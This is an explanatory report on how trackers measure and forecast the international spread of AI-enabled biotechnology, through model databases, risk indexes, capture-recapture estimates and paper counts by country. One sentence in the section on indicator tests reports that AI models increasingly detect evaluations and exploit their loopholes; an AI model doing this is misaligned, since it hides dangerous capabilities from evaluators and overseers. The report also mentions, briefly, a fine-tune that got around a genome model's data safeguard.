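# Tracking and Forecasting the International Spread of AI-Enabled Biotechnology: Methods and Their Reliability

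## What is tracked and what makes a measure reliable

AI-enabled biotechnology uses artificial intelligence (AI), often with automated laboratories, to design, make and test biological molecules and organisms. Researchers use it to look for new medicines, enzymes and materials. Some of the same abilities could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, and most have commercial value. Governments, research institutes and companies therefore try to learn which countries and firms have these abilities and how soon others will catch up.

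Trackers cannot directly observe capability, meaning what a country, company or AI system can actually do, because it lies partly in unreleased software and the practical skills of laboratory staff. They can count papers, patents, purchases, models and machines as indicators of capability, but some of these are much better indicators than others.

### Tools, models and laboratories

The most specialised tools that trackers follow are AI-enabled biological tools, which are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. A current example is RFD4-Proteina, a protein-design model that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chip company NVIDIA released under an open-source licence in October 2026. According to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026),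 it succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computational benchmarks and generates candidates five to ten times faster. Laboratory tests confirmed that its proteins behave as intended.

Trackers also follow general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, which were not built for biology but can help with it. An agent is such a model given planning, memory and outside tools so that it can carry out long tasks on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) reported that the company's models design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five target proteins. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reported that 35 of 322 tested designs, or 10.9%, bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a forerunner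 of RFD4-Proteina, reported 19%. OpenAI's models still relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for the 322 designs and to screen the candidates.

Laboratory automation means robots and software that carry out experiments with little manual work. In a cloud laboratory, customers use such equipment remotely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project that connected GPT-5 to the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company. GPT-5 proposed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and the data went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. The project tested only one protein, and people still had to oversee reagent handling.

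The boundaries between these categories are getting harder to draw. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general language model that can call up a built-in module for predicting protein structures. The protein training lowered the model's accuracy on a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 77.4% to 70.3%. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* presents a life-sciences model that combines specialist knowledge with the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, which the company offers only to organisations that qualify for its trusted-access programme. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes some biological models as general-purpose because users can adapt them to many tasks within biology. Two trackers that classify such models differently can therefore publish different totals even if neither has missed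 a model.

Combinations of AI agents and biological tools are a bigger problem for tracking than labels are. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, warns that an agent working with biological tools may have capabilities that evaluating either alone would not reveal. Separate lists of tools and agents, even if complete, would not record these combinations.

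### From money to routine use

Official statisticians have long sorted the indicators of science by stage. Statistics Canada's *Science and Technology* separates inputs (money, people, equipment) from outputs (innovations, patents, publications). In *STI indicators* (2025), CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises Viet Nam on what to collect and lists activities and outcomes as well as inputs and outputs. For AI-enabled biotechnology, a workable sequence is inputs (money, people, data, equipment), outputs (models, papers, patents), capability, and finally routine use.

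Take an invented country, Velmark, that sets out to become good at protein design.

| Stage | What happens in Velmark | Records it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, years 1–2 | The science ministry funds a national centre, which hires staff, assembles protein data, rents computing time and buys robots | Budget lines, grant awards, job advertisements, procurement notices (public documents in which a buyer asks for bids or names the winner), customs data |
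| Outputs, years 2–3 | The centre trains a model and publishes it | Preprints, a model file on a public website, patent applications |
| Capability, years 3–4 | Its designs start to work in the laboratory as often as those of the best foreign groups | Sometimes a results table in a paper; otherwise only internal data |
| Routine use, year 5 onward | Drug and enzyme firms across the country use the model every week | Customer contracts, product filings, surveys of firms |

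Records are plentiful for the first two stages but scarce for capability, which most people are asking about. One stage also does not necessarily lead to the next. Velmark's robots may stand idle for lack of trained operators, or its model may produce designs that fail in the lab. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 29,000 AI-related papers in the life sciences for 2025, up more than a quarter in a year, but also described a persistent gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can afford to test.

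Velmark can also skip most of the chain. Developing RFD4-Proteina took many funders and a donated computing grant, all of which UW Medicine names. A laboratory in Velmark that downloads the finished model gets much of the benefit but leaves no such funding or computing records. This is diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to other countries, companies or users, and open release makes it quick and hard to see. A lack of procurement records is therefore weak evidence that a country lacks the capability.

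A US case shows how long the stages take in practice. In July 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025) announced a $4.66 million contract for an automated microbe laboratory, later named AMP2, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The energy secretary commissioned it that December, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL* (2025). EMSL (2025), the user facility that houses AMP2, reserved it for a federal AI programme through fiscal year 2026 and planned to open it to other researchers only in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That makes at least 14 months from contract to general access for a fairly small machine. AMP2 is the prototype for M2PC, a much larger laboratory for which Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced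 a contract of up to $47 million in December 2025. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reported that M2PC should be operating by 2030.

The last link gets the least attention. Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that assessments of national power put too much weight on who makes new advances. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce world-first breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread and adopt them across the economy. A country can be strong in one and weak in the other. If Velmark had one brilliant centre but no firms able to use its model, counts of papers and models would make the country look stronger than it is.

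### Four tests for an indicator

Coverage is the share of the relevant models, papers, purchases or laboratories that a data source contains. Nobody knows the total number of these, so coverage can't be calculated exactly. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, for example, covers 1,196 models found by searching for papers that introduce them, so it misses models without a paper. Low coverage does limited harm when it is similar across the groups being compared. But suppose a database lists 40 models each for Velmark and a rival, and these are 80% of Velmark's models and 40% of the rival's. The two look equal, even though Velmark has 50 models and the rival has 100. Coverage in this field is unlikely to be even, because sensitive material is the most likely to be missing. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators report biological and chemical test results in varying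 detail and withhold some entirely.

Validity is how closely an indicator follows the capability it stands for. It depends heavily on the task chosen, as OpenAI's protein design work shows. With the same family of models, new binding proteins worked 10.9% of the time, but when GPT-6 redesigned the binding loops of nanobodies (small antibodies), 凤凰网科技 reported that 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound. The choice of unit matters too. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts the Ginkgo project as 36,000 experiments, but one could as fairly count it as 580 plates or six rounds. A deeper problem is that tests of misuse generally examine one tool at a time, while real work uses several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether such tests understate or overstate the risk.

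Lag is the time between a change in capability and its appearance in an indicator. The faster a capability changes, the larger the error a given lag causes. If a capability doubles every year, an indicator that runs 18 months late understates it by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The early trials of whether AI helps people with tasks related to biological weapons mostly found small or no effects, and Bengio and colleagues say that they quickly became outdated as models improved. The November protein results were also behind when they came out, because GPT-6.2, rather than OpenAI's newest internal model, had designed the binders for the laboratory. On MotifBench, a computational test of protein design, the newest model met the criteria with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

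Lag can also be negative. The AMP2 contract came months before the machine was operational. Purchases are therefore useful for early warning, but a count of them includes projects that will later fail.

Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for the people or systems under study to change the indicator without changing the capability it measures. They may want to raise or lower the indicator. Velmark could split one project into five papers to climb a ranking, or it could tell a military laboratory to publish nothing and buy its robots through a distributor. Purchases are expensive to inflate because somebody has to pay for the robots, but they can be easy to hide. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

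No indicator does well on all four. A laboratory test of a single model can have high validity but almost no coverage, while a national paper count has broad coverage but low validity.

### Estimating the present and forecasting the future

Estimates of present capability and forecasts need different methods and different checks, but published assessments often run them together. Better access to laboratories would show which countries can design a working protein binder today, but only waiting will show which can do so in 2029. NTI wrote in May 2026 that laboratory automation was expected to advance, which is a forecast. It also wrote that automation had not yet produced the transformative changes some had anticipated, which is an estimate of the present and counts against some earlier forecasts. The M2PC contract also mixes the two, since the award is a fact and the opening date is a prediction.

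Errors about the present carry over into forecasts. If a capability doubles every year, a starting estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts every predicted date by a year, even if the growth rate is right. The growth rate is also rarely known. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, signed by biosecurity and AI experts, calls for tracking technological developments but acknowledges that future advances are difficult to predict.

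### Who needs the answers

Biosecurity officials want early warning of tools that could help someone cause serious harm. They need to know the most dangerous tool an outsider could obtain, so national totals are of little use to them. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the research organisation RAND, summarises an earlier index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That index rated 57 leading tools, marking 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 more for case-by-case follow-up. When a flag leads only to a few days of expert review, a false alarm does little harm but a missed tool may do a great deal, so officials can accept rough validity if coverage is wide and lag is short. They currently have neither. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and says that no dedicated global observatory exists. It is building one that would screen new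 tools automatically before experts look at them. False alarms do more harm when the response is a restriction. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

Export-control agencies face the narrower question of whether to allow the sale of a particular item to a particular buyer, so they need to know if the buyer's country can already make the item or get it elsewhere. If they overestimate foreign capability, they may drop a control that still works, and if they underestimate it, they keep one that costs domestic firms sales without stopping anything. They don't need a complete national count, but an error about the specific machine, model or company leads directly to a bad decision. Some of these decisions are irreversible, because agencies cannot use licence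 rules to recall a model once its weights are public.

Industrial planners want to know who is ahead and where to spend. The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to recommend ways to advance American leadership. In the commission's 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, its chair and vice chair wrote that a little over a year earlier they had considered the United States still ahead, but now believed it was falling behind in key areas. The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years and for an Office of Global Competition Analysis with a foresight function.

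Planners can miss many individual tools and still decide well. They can also tolerate a large error if it is constant. An index that misses a third of every country's firms every year still gets the ranking and the growth rates right. Errors that differ between countries or change over time mislead planners, and so does comparing countries at different points on the chain. The commission cites patents, companies and Nobel prizes, which accumulate over decades, as evidence of American strength. Its evidence of China's rise includes a 400-fold increase in spending on biopharmaceutical research over ten years, which is an input, and the size of one company's AI model, which is an output. Even if all these figures are correct, they don't show which country is better at designing a protein that works.

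## Counting AI models built for biology

The most direct way to find out who builds AI for biology is to list the models. Most developers are academics who describe their models in papers, so a tracker can do much of the work using public paper indexes. The hard part is picking out the relevant papers from tens of thousands of others. One of the largest public lists relies on language models for almost all of this screening.

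### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compiled that list for the funder Sentinel Bio. It covers models released since about September 2024 in nine categories, which range from protein engineering to agents that plan research. Staff ran keyword searches for each category in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic papers, and in ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server. They also added well-known models by hand. The searches returned about 34,000 candidate papers.

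Epoch AI then used GPT-5-mini to check each paper's title and abstract and mark "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it described training a suitable model. Epoch AI kept the papers marked "maybe" because, at this stage, missing a relevant paper is worse than reading an irrelevant one. It used a language model to repeat the check on the full texts. Scripts could not download 643 papers, so staff downloaded 478 by hand and dropped the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually.

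In the last automated step, Gemini 3.0 Flash read the remaining papers and recorded each model's name, category, size, training data, availability and any older model it builds on. The instructions required a word-for-word quote from the paper to support each value, and a blank where the paper gave none. This step produced entries for 1,196 models. A researcher checked all the fields for 72 "notable" models. Of the other 1,124 entries, staff checked only those that reported safeguards against misuse.

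Epoch AI gives no error rate for the screening. If even 1% of the roughly 33,000 papers that the two screens rejected described a suitable model, the database would lack 330 relevant papers, a large number compared with its 1,196 models. Having people check 1,000 randomly chosen rejects would be a fairly easy way to estimate the share wrongly rejected.

The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI told Gemini to enter each official variant separately, so a group that releases small, medium and large versions of the same model can have three entries.

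Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes an earlier list, which had 368 models in June 2025 and came mainly from a literature review. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced its expansion in 2025, gave priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. The increase from 368 to 1,196 models does not measure growth in the field, because the new list uses a different method and covers a different period. Despite these differences, the share of models with any safeguards barely changed, from just under 3% to 3.2%. The 3.2% is more likely to be too low than too high, because staff checked the safeguards that Gemini found but not the ones it may have missed.

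### Which countries and institutions build them

The United States and China together account for most of the models in the 2026 database. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland have far fewer, and many other countries have a handful each. Universities produced the vast majority of the models, ahead of research institutes and companies, though Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about what biotech and drug companies build in-house.

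These findings rest on the 865 models, or 72%, for which the database has location data. The missing locations could change how countries rank. Suppose that 260 of the 865 models (30%) came from Velmark, the invented country. If none of the 331 models without a location were Velmark's, its true share would be 22%. If all of them were, it would be 49%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the missing locations may not be random, because papers from some journals or countries may list affiliations in ways that software handles badly. Automation tripled the length of the list, but the information about each entry is much poorer. The older list of 368 models has a country for 97% of them, so the same 30% would mean a true share between 29% and 32%.

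The problem gets worse for narrower questions. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a project from an April 2026 hackathon, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) tried to assign 361 protein-engineering models from Epoch AI's data to countries, using the corresponding author's institution. They could place only 103, of which 42 were American and 11 British. The United States has 41% of the models they placed, but its share of all 361 could be anywhere from 12% to 83%. Their count also leaves out influential protein models such as ESM3, because Epoch AI classifies these as "general purpose".

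Epoch AI records the country where an organisation has its headquarters, so a model that an American company's researchers built in Zurich would count as American. Of the models with location data, 29% involve organisations from more than one country, so the national shares depend partly on how credit is divided between countries.

Among the 72 notable models, companies are far more prominent and the American lead is larger. This may be partly because companies and American groups build the models that matter most, but the definition of "notable" also favours them. A model qualifies if its paper has more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, if its code has more than 1,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, if a noteworthy person or group made it, or if Epoch AI has some other reason to include it. The list provided to help Gemini recognise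 noteworthy groups begins with some twenty American and British names, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harvard and Oxford.

The notable group also includes general-purpose models from the big AI companies. Epoch AI's percentages for safeguards imply that the database has slightly more than 20 of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They make up about 2% of the whole database but, if all of them count as notable, around 30% of the notable group. A comparison of which countries lead in specialised biological tools should exclude them.

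### Picking out the tools that matter for biosecurity

Biosecurity officials need to pick out the few most dangerous tools from lists like this one. To help them do this, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Zakaria, a member of the team, describes its method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026).

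The team defined eight categories of tool and searched for them in three ways. A literature search contributed 890 tools, expert suggestions 196 and a targeted search 45, for a total of 1,131 unique tools from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the total as 1,107, also from 76 countries. The two totals differ by about 2%, which does not affect the conclusions. The counts from the three searches add up exactly to the number of unique tools, so the team seems to have credited each tool to a single search. If so, just over a fifth came from outside the main literature search. Epoch AI relied on its staff's knowledge of notable models to find those that a literature search would miss.

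The team shortlisted 367 of the 1,131 tools that might have frontier capabilities. It then cut these to a "minimal set" of 57 tools from 24 countries, chosen to cover a variety of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. The team scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores. It judged that 51% of the 57 tools needed no immediate action, 26% might need action, and 23% (the 13 tools that RAND labels "Red") needed action.

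The team chose the 57 tools partly for their potential for misuse, so the share rated red, nearly a quarter, does not apply to biological AI tools in general. If no other tool deserved a red rating, the share would be 13 of 1,131, or about 1%. If the rest of the 367 shortlisted tools deserved red ratings as often as the 57 did, it would be about 7%.

The findings on access are more worrying. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones (8 of 13) were fully open-source. Reclassifying just one of those 13 would change the second figure by almost eight percentage points. The index also showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, which suggests that developers had not been systematically restricting the riskier tools. But with only 57 tools, a correlation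 weaker than about 0.26 would not be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a mild tendency towards caution.

Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings, because the index does not name its finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution, since a public ranking of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to misuse them. The choice seems reasonable, but it means governments have to take the scoring largely on trust.

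A one-off index also goes out of date quickly. Zakaria notes that most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research, and Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many tools in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years. RAND therefore plans to automate much of the work in its Risk Index Observatory. Automated web searches would look for new tools in near-real time, and a language model specialised in the field would then read their technical descriptions, make a first risk assessment and rank them for expert review. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own models from the models' characteristics and release plans.

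If the observatory works, it could reduce the lag from a year or more to perhaps a few days, at least for tools with a public description. It has the same weakness as Epoch AI's screening, because experts would mostly see the tools that the language model ranked highly and might never learn about those it wrongly ranked low. Also sending them a random sample of low-ranked tools would show how often such errors occur.

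### Estimating what the lists miss

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to estimate the total number of AI models from incomplete lists.

Suppose list A has 800 models, list B has 500, and 250 are on both. List B therefore contains 250 of the 800 models on list A, or 31%. If models on list A are no more and no less likely than others to be on list B, then B must also contain about 31% of all models that exist. Since B has 500 models, the total is

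800 × 500 / 250 = 1,600.

The two lists together show 800 + 500 − 250 = 1,050 models, so about 550 are on neither.

The condition about likelihood rarely holds when both lists come from similar sources. Both will probably include a protein-design model from a famous laboratory with a paper in a major journal, and both will probably miss a model from a little-known institute with a vaguely worded abstract in a minor journal. The overlap then consists disproportionately of prominent models, which makes each list look more complete than it is and makes the estimate too low.

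The invented figures above could easily arise if there were 2,250 models. In the table, 250 of these are prominent and 2,000 are obscure. Each list includes 80% of the prominent models, while list A includes 30% of the obscure ones and list B includes 15%.

| Group | Models that exist | On list A | On list B | On both | Two-list estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent | 250 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 250 |
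| Obscure | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 90 | 2,000 |
| All models together | 2,250 | 800 | 500 | 250 | 1,600 |

The formula gives the right answer within each group but undercounts by 650 when applied to all the models at once. Trackers can improve the estimate by splitting the lists into groups, for example by citations, country or type of institution, then applying the formula to each group and adding up the results. Splitting does not help count models that neither list could have contained, such as those that companies never publish. If both lists draw only on the same paper indexes, the formula at best estimates how many models have a paper in those indexes.

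Poor matching has the opposite effect. If 50 of the 250 shared models appear under different names, the compilers will count an overlap of 200, and the estimate rises to 2,000. This is a risk with Epoch AI's data, which lists any model its authors did not name as "[Unnamed model]". Families of models are also hard to match. Manlangit and colleagues found RFdiffusion2 and RFdiffusion3 in one Epoch AI dataset but only the original RFdiffusion in another. They concluded that general lists undercount specialised tools, though the difference may be due as much to the dates each dataset covers.

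Epoch AI's 2026 database and the Global Risk Index would be a poor pair for such an estimate. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index, and collaborators at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied its initial keywords, so the two searches miss many of the same kinds of model. They can also share at most a year's worth of models, because Epoch AI's database starts in about September 2024 and the index came out a year later.

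Comparing the index's literature search with its expert suggestions looks more promising, because experts don't depend on keywords the way a database search does. If the team published how many of the experts' suggestions the literature search had also found, others could estimate how many tools both had missed. A third inventory, *Biological AI models* (2026) from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, draws on a dataset of 480 models. Comparing it with either list could also help, to the extent that its compilers searched in different places.

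### Who uses the models

Even a complete list of models would show only who builds them, not who uses them. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone in any country can download and run the models.

Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the models in its 2026 database and public code for running the model for 58%. The figure for weights is probably too low, because Gemini could record open weights only if the paper explicitly mentioned them, and some papers just link to a web page that holds both code and weights. Only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an online interface that the developer controls, which at least gives the developer a record of who uses them.

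Fine-tuning makes it harder to say who built a model. It means adapting a trained model to a narrower task with a smaller dataset, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Of the 1,196 models, 253 (21%) are fine-tuned versions of another model. The most common base is ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, with 58 fine-tuned versions, followed by ProtBERT with 15.

If a Velmark university fine-tunes ESM-2 to predict which enzymes tolerate heat, the database counts one model for Velmark, although Meta did most of the training. ESM-2 dates from 2022, so a count of models released since September 2024 excludes it. A national ranking based on such a count therefore understates how much countries depend on a few foreign models. If Meta had never released ESM-2, some of those 58 teams would have used another base model, but others might have had nothing to publish.

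The same data are more useful as evidence of diffusion. Fine-tuning takes suitable data and some skill, so a published fine-tuned model is good evidence that a group can use the base model. For each fine-tuned model, Epoch AI records the base model and, where it can, the institutions that did the fine-tuning, so analysts could map which countries build on whose models. The database also lists which models an AI agent calls on, so it includes some combinations of agents and tools that separate lists would miss.

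Fine-tuned models matter for biosecurity as well, since they may have abilities that the original developer tried to prevent. The developers of Evo 2, an open genome model, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later got around that precaution by fine-tuning the model, although the resulting ability was modest. A tracker who rated only the original release would have missed that ability.

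Fine-tuning counts still leave out most users. A drug company that runs ESM-2 every day to rank candidate proteins publishes no new model, so these counts miss it. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, display download counts, which seem to offer a way to detect such users.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Suppose a university downloads a model once and puts it on a shared server, where 200 researchers use it, while a company's testing software downloads a fresh copy every night and nobody looks at the results. After a year, the university has one download and the company has 365. Someone can also inflate a model's count by writing a script to download it repeatedly. Public totals usually aren't broken down by country, and even the host's own logs may show the location of a rented cloud server instead of the user's location.

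GitHub stars, which Epoch AI uses as a rough sign of uptake, have similar problems. They show only that people noticed a model, and people seldom remove their stars when they stop using it.

The main advantage of download counts is that they can show a surge of interest within days, while a fine-tuned model may take months to appear in a paper. They are most useful for following one model on one site over time. If downloads of an obscure pathogen-prediction model jump tenfold in a week, somebody should find out why, though the cause may be a university course or a faulty script. To compare countries, analysts would need hosts to publish the number of distinct accounts in each country that download each model, and those figures would still miss people who got the model from a colleague.

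## Counting papers and citations by country

Papers are a much larger source of evidence than lists of models, and the main databases already record each author's institution and country. Bibliometrics, which measures research by counting papers, authors and citations, is therefore a popular way to rank countries in biotechnology. But the rankings can contradict each other. In synthetic biology (the design of organisms with new functions), for example, one recent American report credits the United States with about 50% more papers than China, while another credits China with more than eight times as many highly cited papers as the United States.

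### How the Critical Technology Tracker works

One of the most prominent rankings is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version. According to the South China Morning Post, the US State Department funded that version.

For each technology, ASPI's staff write search terms and use them to find papers in the Web of Science Core Collection, a large database of journal and conference papers. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) describes a dataset of 6.8 million papers published from 2003 to 2023, excluding book reviews, letters and retracted papers. ASPI then keeps the 10% with the most citations, comparing papers only with others from the same year because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

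ASPI divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, then divides each author's share among the institutions the author lists. Suppose a paper has five authors, who get 20% each. Three work at a university in Velmark and one works at Harvard. The fifth lists both the Velmark university and a German institute, so each gets 10%. Velmark's total is 70%, the United States gets 20% and Germany gets 10%. Under "whole counting", a common alternative, each of the three countries would get credit for one full paper. ASPI's method stops papers with dozens of authors from dominating the count, but it gives the scientist who led the work no more credit than one who ran a single test.

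ASPI adds up these credits over five years to get each country's share of high-impact research. It also reports each country's H-index, the largest number *h* such that the country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If the two measures rank different countries first, ASPI considers the lead too close to call.

The tracker also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. A "high" rating requires the leading country to have at least three times as much high-impact research as the runner-up and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. A "medium" rating requires at least twice as much research and at least five of those institutions. If the leading country has 3.5 times the runner-up's output but only four of the top ten institutions, the tracker rates the risk "low", because a country must meet both conditions for a higher rating.

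The second condition depends on what ASPI treats as one institution. In 2024 it split the University of California into its campuses and merged several US health institutes into one. It still counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of many institutes, as a single institution. Splitting it could put more Chinese institutions in a top ten, or fewer if the separate institutes were too small to qualify, so a rating can change without any change in the research.

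The five-year window evens out unusual years but adds lag. If a country's share rises steadily, its five-year average roughly equals its share in the middle year, which is two years out of date by the end of the window. ASPI's March 2026 update also includes papers from 2025, some of which had been out for only about three months. A handful of citations may be enough to put a paper that new in the top 10%, so luck and quick citations from colleagues matter more.

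### The 2026 results for biotechnology

*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, reports that China published the most high-impact papers in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021–2025, up from 66 in 2020–2024. Two of the three technologies in which China took the lead were in biotechnology. These were genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy, in both of which the United States had led narrowly. The monopoly risk rating for brain-computer interfaces, which ASPI also classes as biotechnology, rose to high. China now has that rating in 41 technologies, up from 33.

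ASPI now reserves most of its detailed figures for members, but older editions give some idea of the margins between countries. The Strategist's *ASPI's critical tech tracker updates* covered seven biotechnology fields in 2023. China led in synthetic biology, biological manufacturing, genome sequencing, and antibiotics and antivirals. The United States led in vaccines, genetic engineering and nuclear medicine, but has since lost its lead in the last two. China produced 27.0% of the high-impact research in the seven fields combined, and the United States produced 25.2%. Synthetic biology was an outlier, where China produced 52.4% of the high-impact research and hosted nine of the top ten institutions.

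The total of 69 out of 74 also depends on which technologies ASPI includes, since each counts equally. The list had 64 technologies a year before the 2025 edition, according to *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025).

### Why two counts of synthetic biology disagree

The count that favours the United States is in *Synthetic Biology* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. Its figures come from a literature review by the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty. McLoughlin describes the review's method, keyword searches on 55 "trends and issues", in *Literature review of the trends and issues in synthetic biology (2012–2023)*. The count that favours China is in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026).

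| Source | Papers counted | Years | United States | China | US papers per Chinese paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCSP | All | 2012–2023 | 20,306 (33.6%) | 13,122 (21.7%) | 1.55 |
| Stanford Emerging Technology Review | Most-cited 10% | 2023 | 41 | Nearly 350 | 0.12 |

The Stanford Review adapted its figures from ASPI's tracker, so they do not independently confirm ASPI's ranking. In *Strange Competition*, Endy (2025) told a US congressional commission that researchers in China publish more than 60% of high-impact synthetic biology, also relying on the tracker. Endy is also the Review's faculty member for biotechnology.

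The two ratios in the table differ by a factor of about 13. The counts behind them cover different years and use different citation cut-offs and search terms. How much each of these contributes to the gap can be roughly estimated.

The choice of years matters most. Endy, citing ASPI's data, says that China had caught up with the United States in high-impact papers by 2017. By 2023 it had 8.5 times as many, so the ratio grew by about 43% a year. If the ratio grew at that rate throughout 2012–2023 and American output stayed flat, China would have about 2.3 times as many papers as the United States over the twelve years. Counting all twelve years instead of just 2023 would then shrink the ratio by a factor of 3.7, or about 4.6 if American output halved over the period. If the gap is treated as a product of factors, the choice of years therefore explains at least half of it and leaves a factor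 of roughly 3 to 3.6 for everything else.

The citation cut-off seems to explain very little. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of global research and development competition in synthetic biology*, a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared the two countries on all papers and on highly cited papers:

| Subfield | US papers per Chinese paper, all papers | US papers per Chinese paper, highly cited papers |
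| --- | --- | --- |
| Underlying technologies | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| Medicine and health | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Chemicals and materials | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Agriculture and food | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Energy and environment | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Restricting the count to highly cited papers makes little difference in three subfields and helps the United States by nearly 40% in the other two. If ASPI's data follow the same pattern, its cut-off isn't why China does so well, though the two studies may define "highly cited" differently. A stricter cut-off would not necessarily favour the United States. Wagner (2023), in *China now publishes more high-quality science than any other nation*, found that China also leads in the top 1% of papers across all of science.

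Counting only papers in the most prestigious journals gives a very different result. In the first three subfields in the table, the United States has between 8 and 13 times as many papers as China in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. This is one reason Wu and colleagues conclude that the United States keeps "a clear leadership position", even though they report that China overtook it in 2018 in the number of papers published per year.

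Most of the rest probably comes from the search terms. The study's ratio for all papers ranges from 1.56 for underlying technologies to 0.64 for energy and environment, a factor of 2.4. A search that finds mainly research tools will therefore tend to put the United States first, and one that finds mainly biofuel research will tend to put China first. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the characteristics of Global synthetic biology research*, searched the same database as ASPI for papers on synthetic biology, but found only 12,040 from 2008 to 2023 and ranked the United States first. In the Academy's count, by contrast, even India overtook the United States in 2023.

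Paper counts may also depend on the search term. Endy recalls that in 2012, worries about public reaction led US funding agencies to narrow their focus to "engineering biology", while China adopted a 20-year roadmap for synthetic biology. A search for "synthetic biology" would be more likely to miss papers by American researchers who adopted their funders' term.

This breakdown is rough, and ASPI could improve it by publishing how many papers of all kinds its search finds in each country. The Convention's secretariat has already released its extracted data and a geographic analysis, so others could try to repeat its count for 2023 alone. Recent years are a better guide to the present state of research than SCSP's twelve-year total, which gives too much weight to a period when China published far less. China probably publishes more synthetic biology research than the United States now, but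 the eightfold lead is specific to ASPI's search.

### Citations from compatriots

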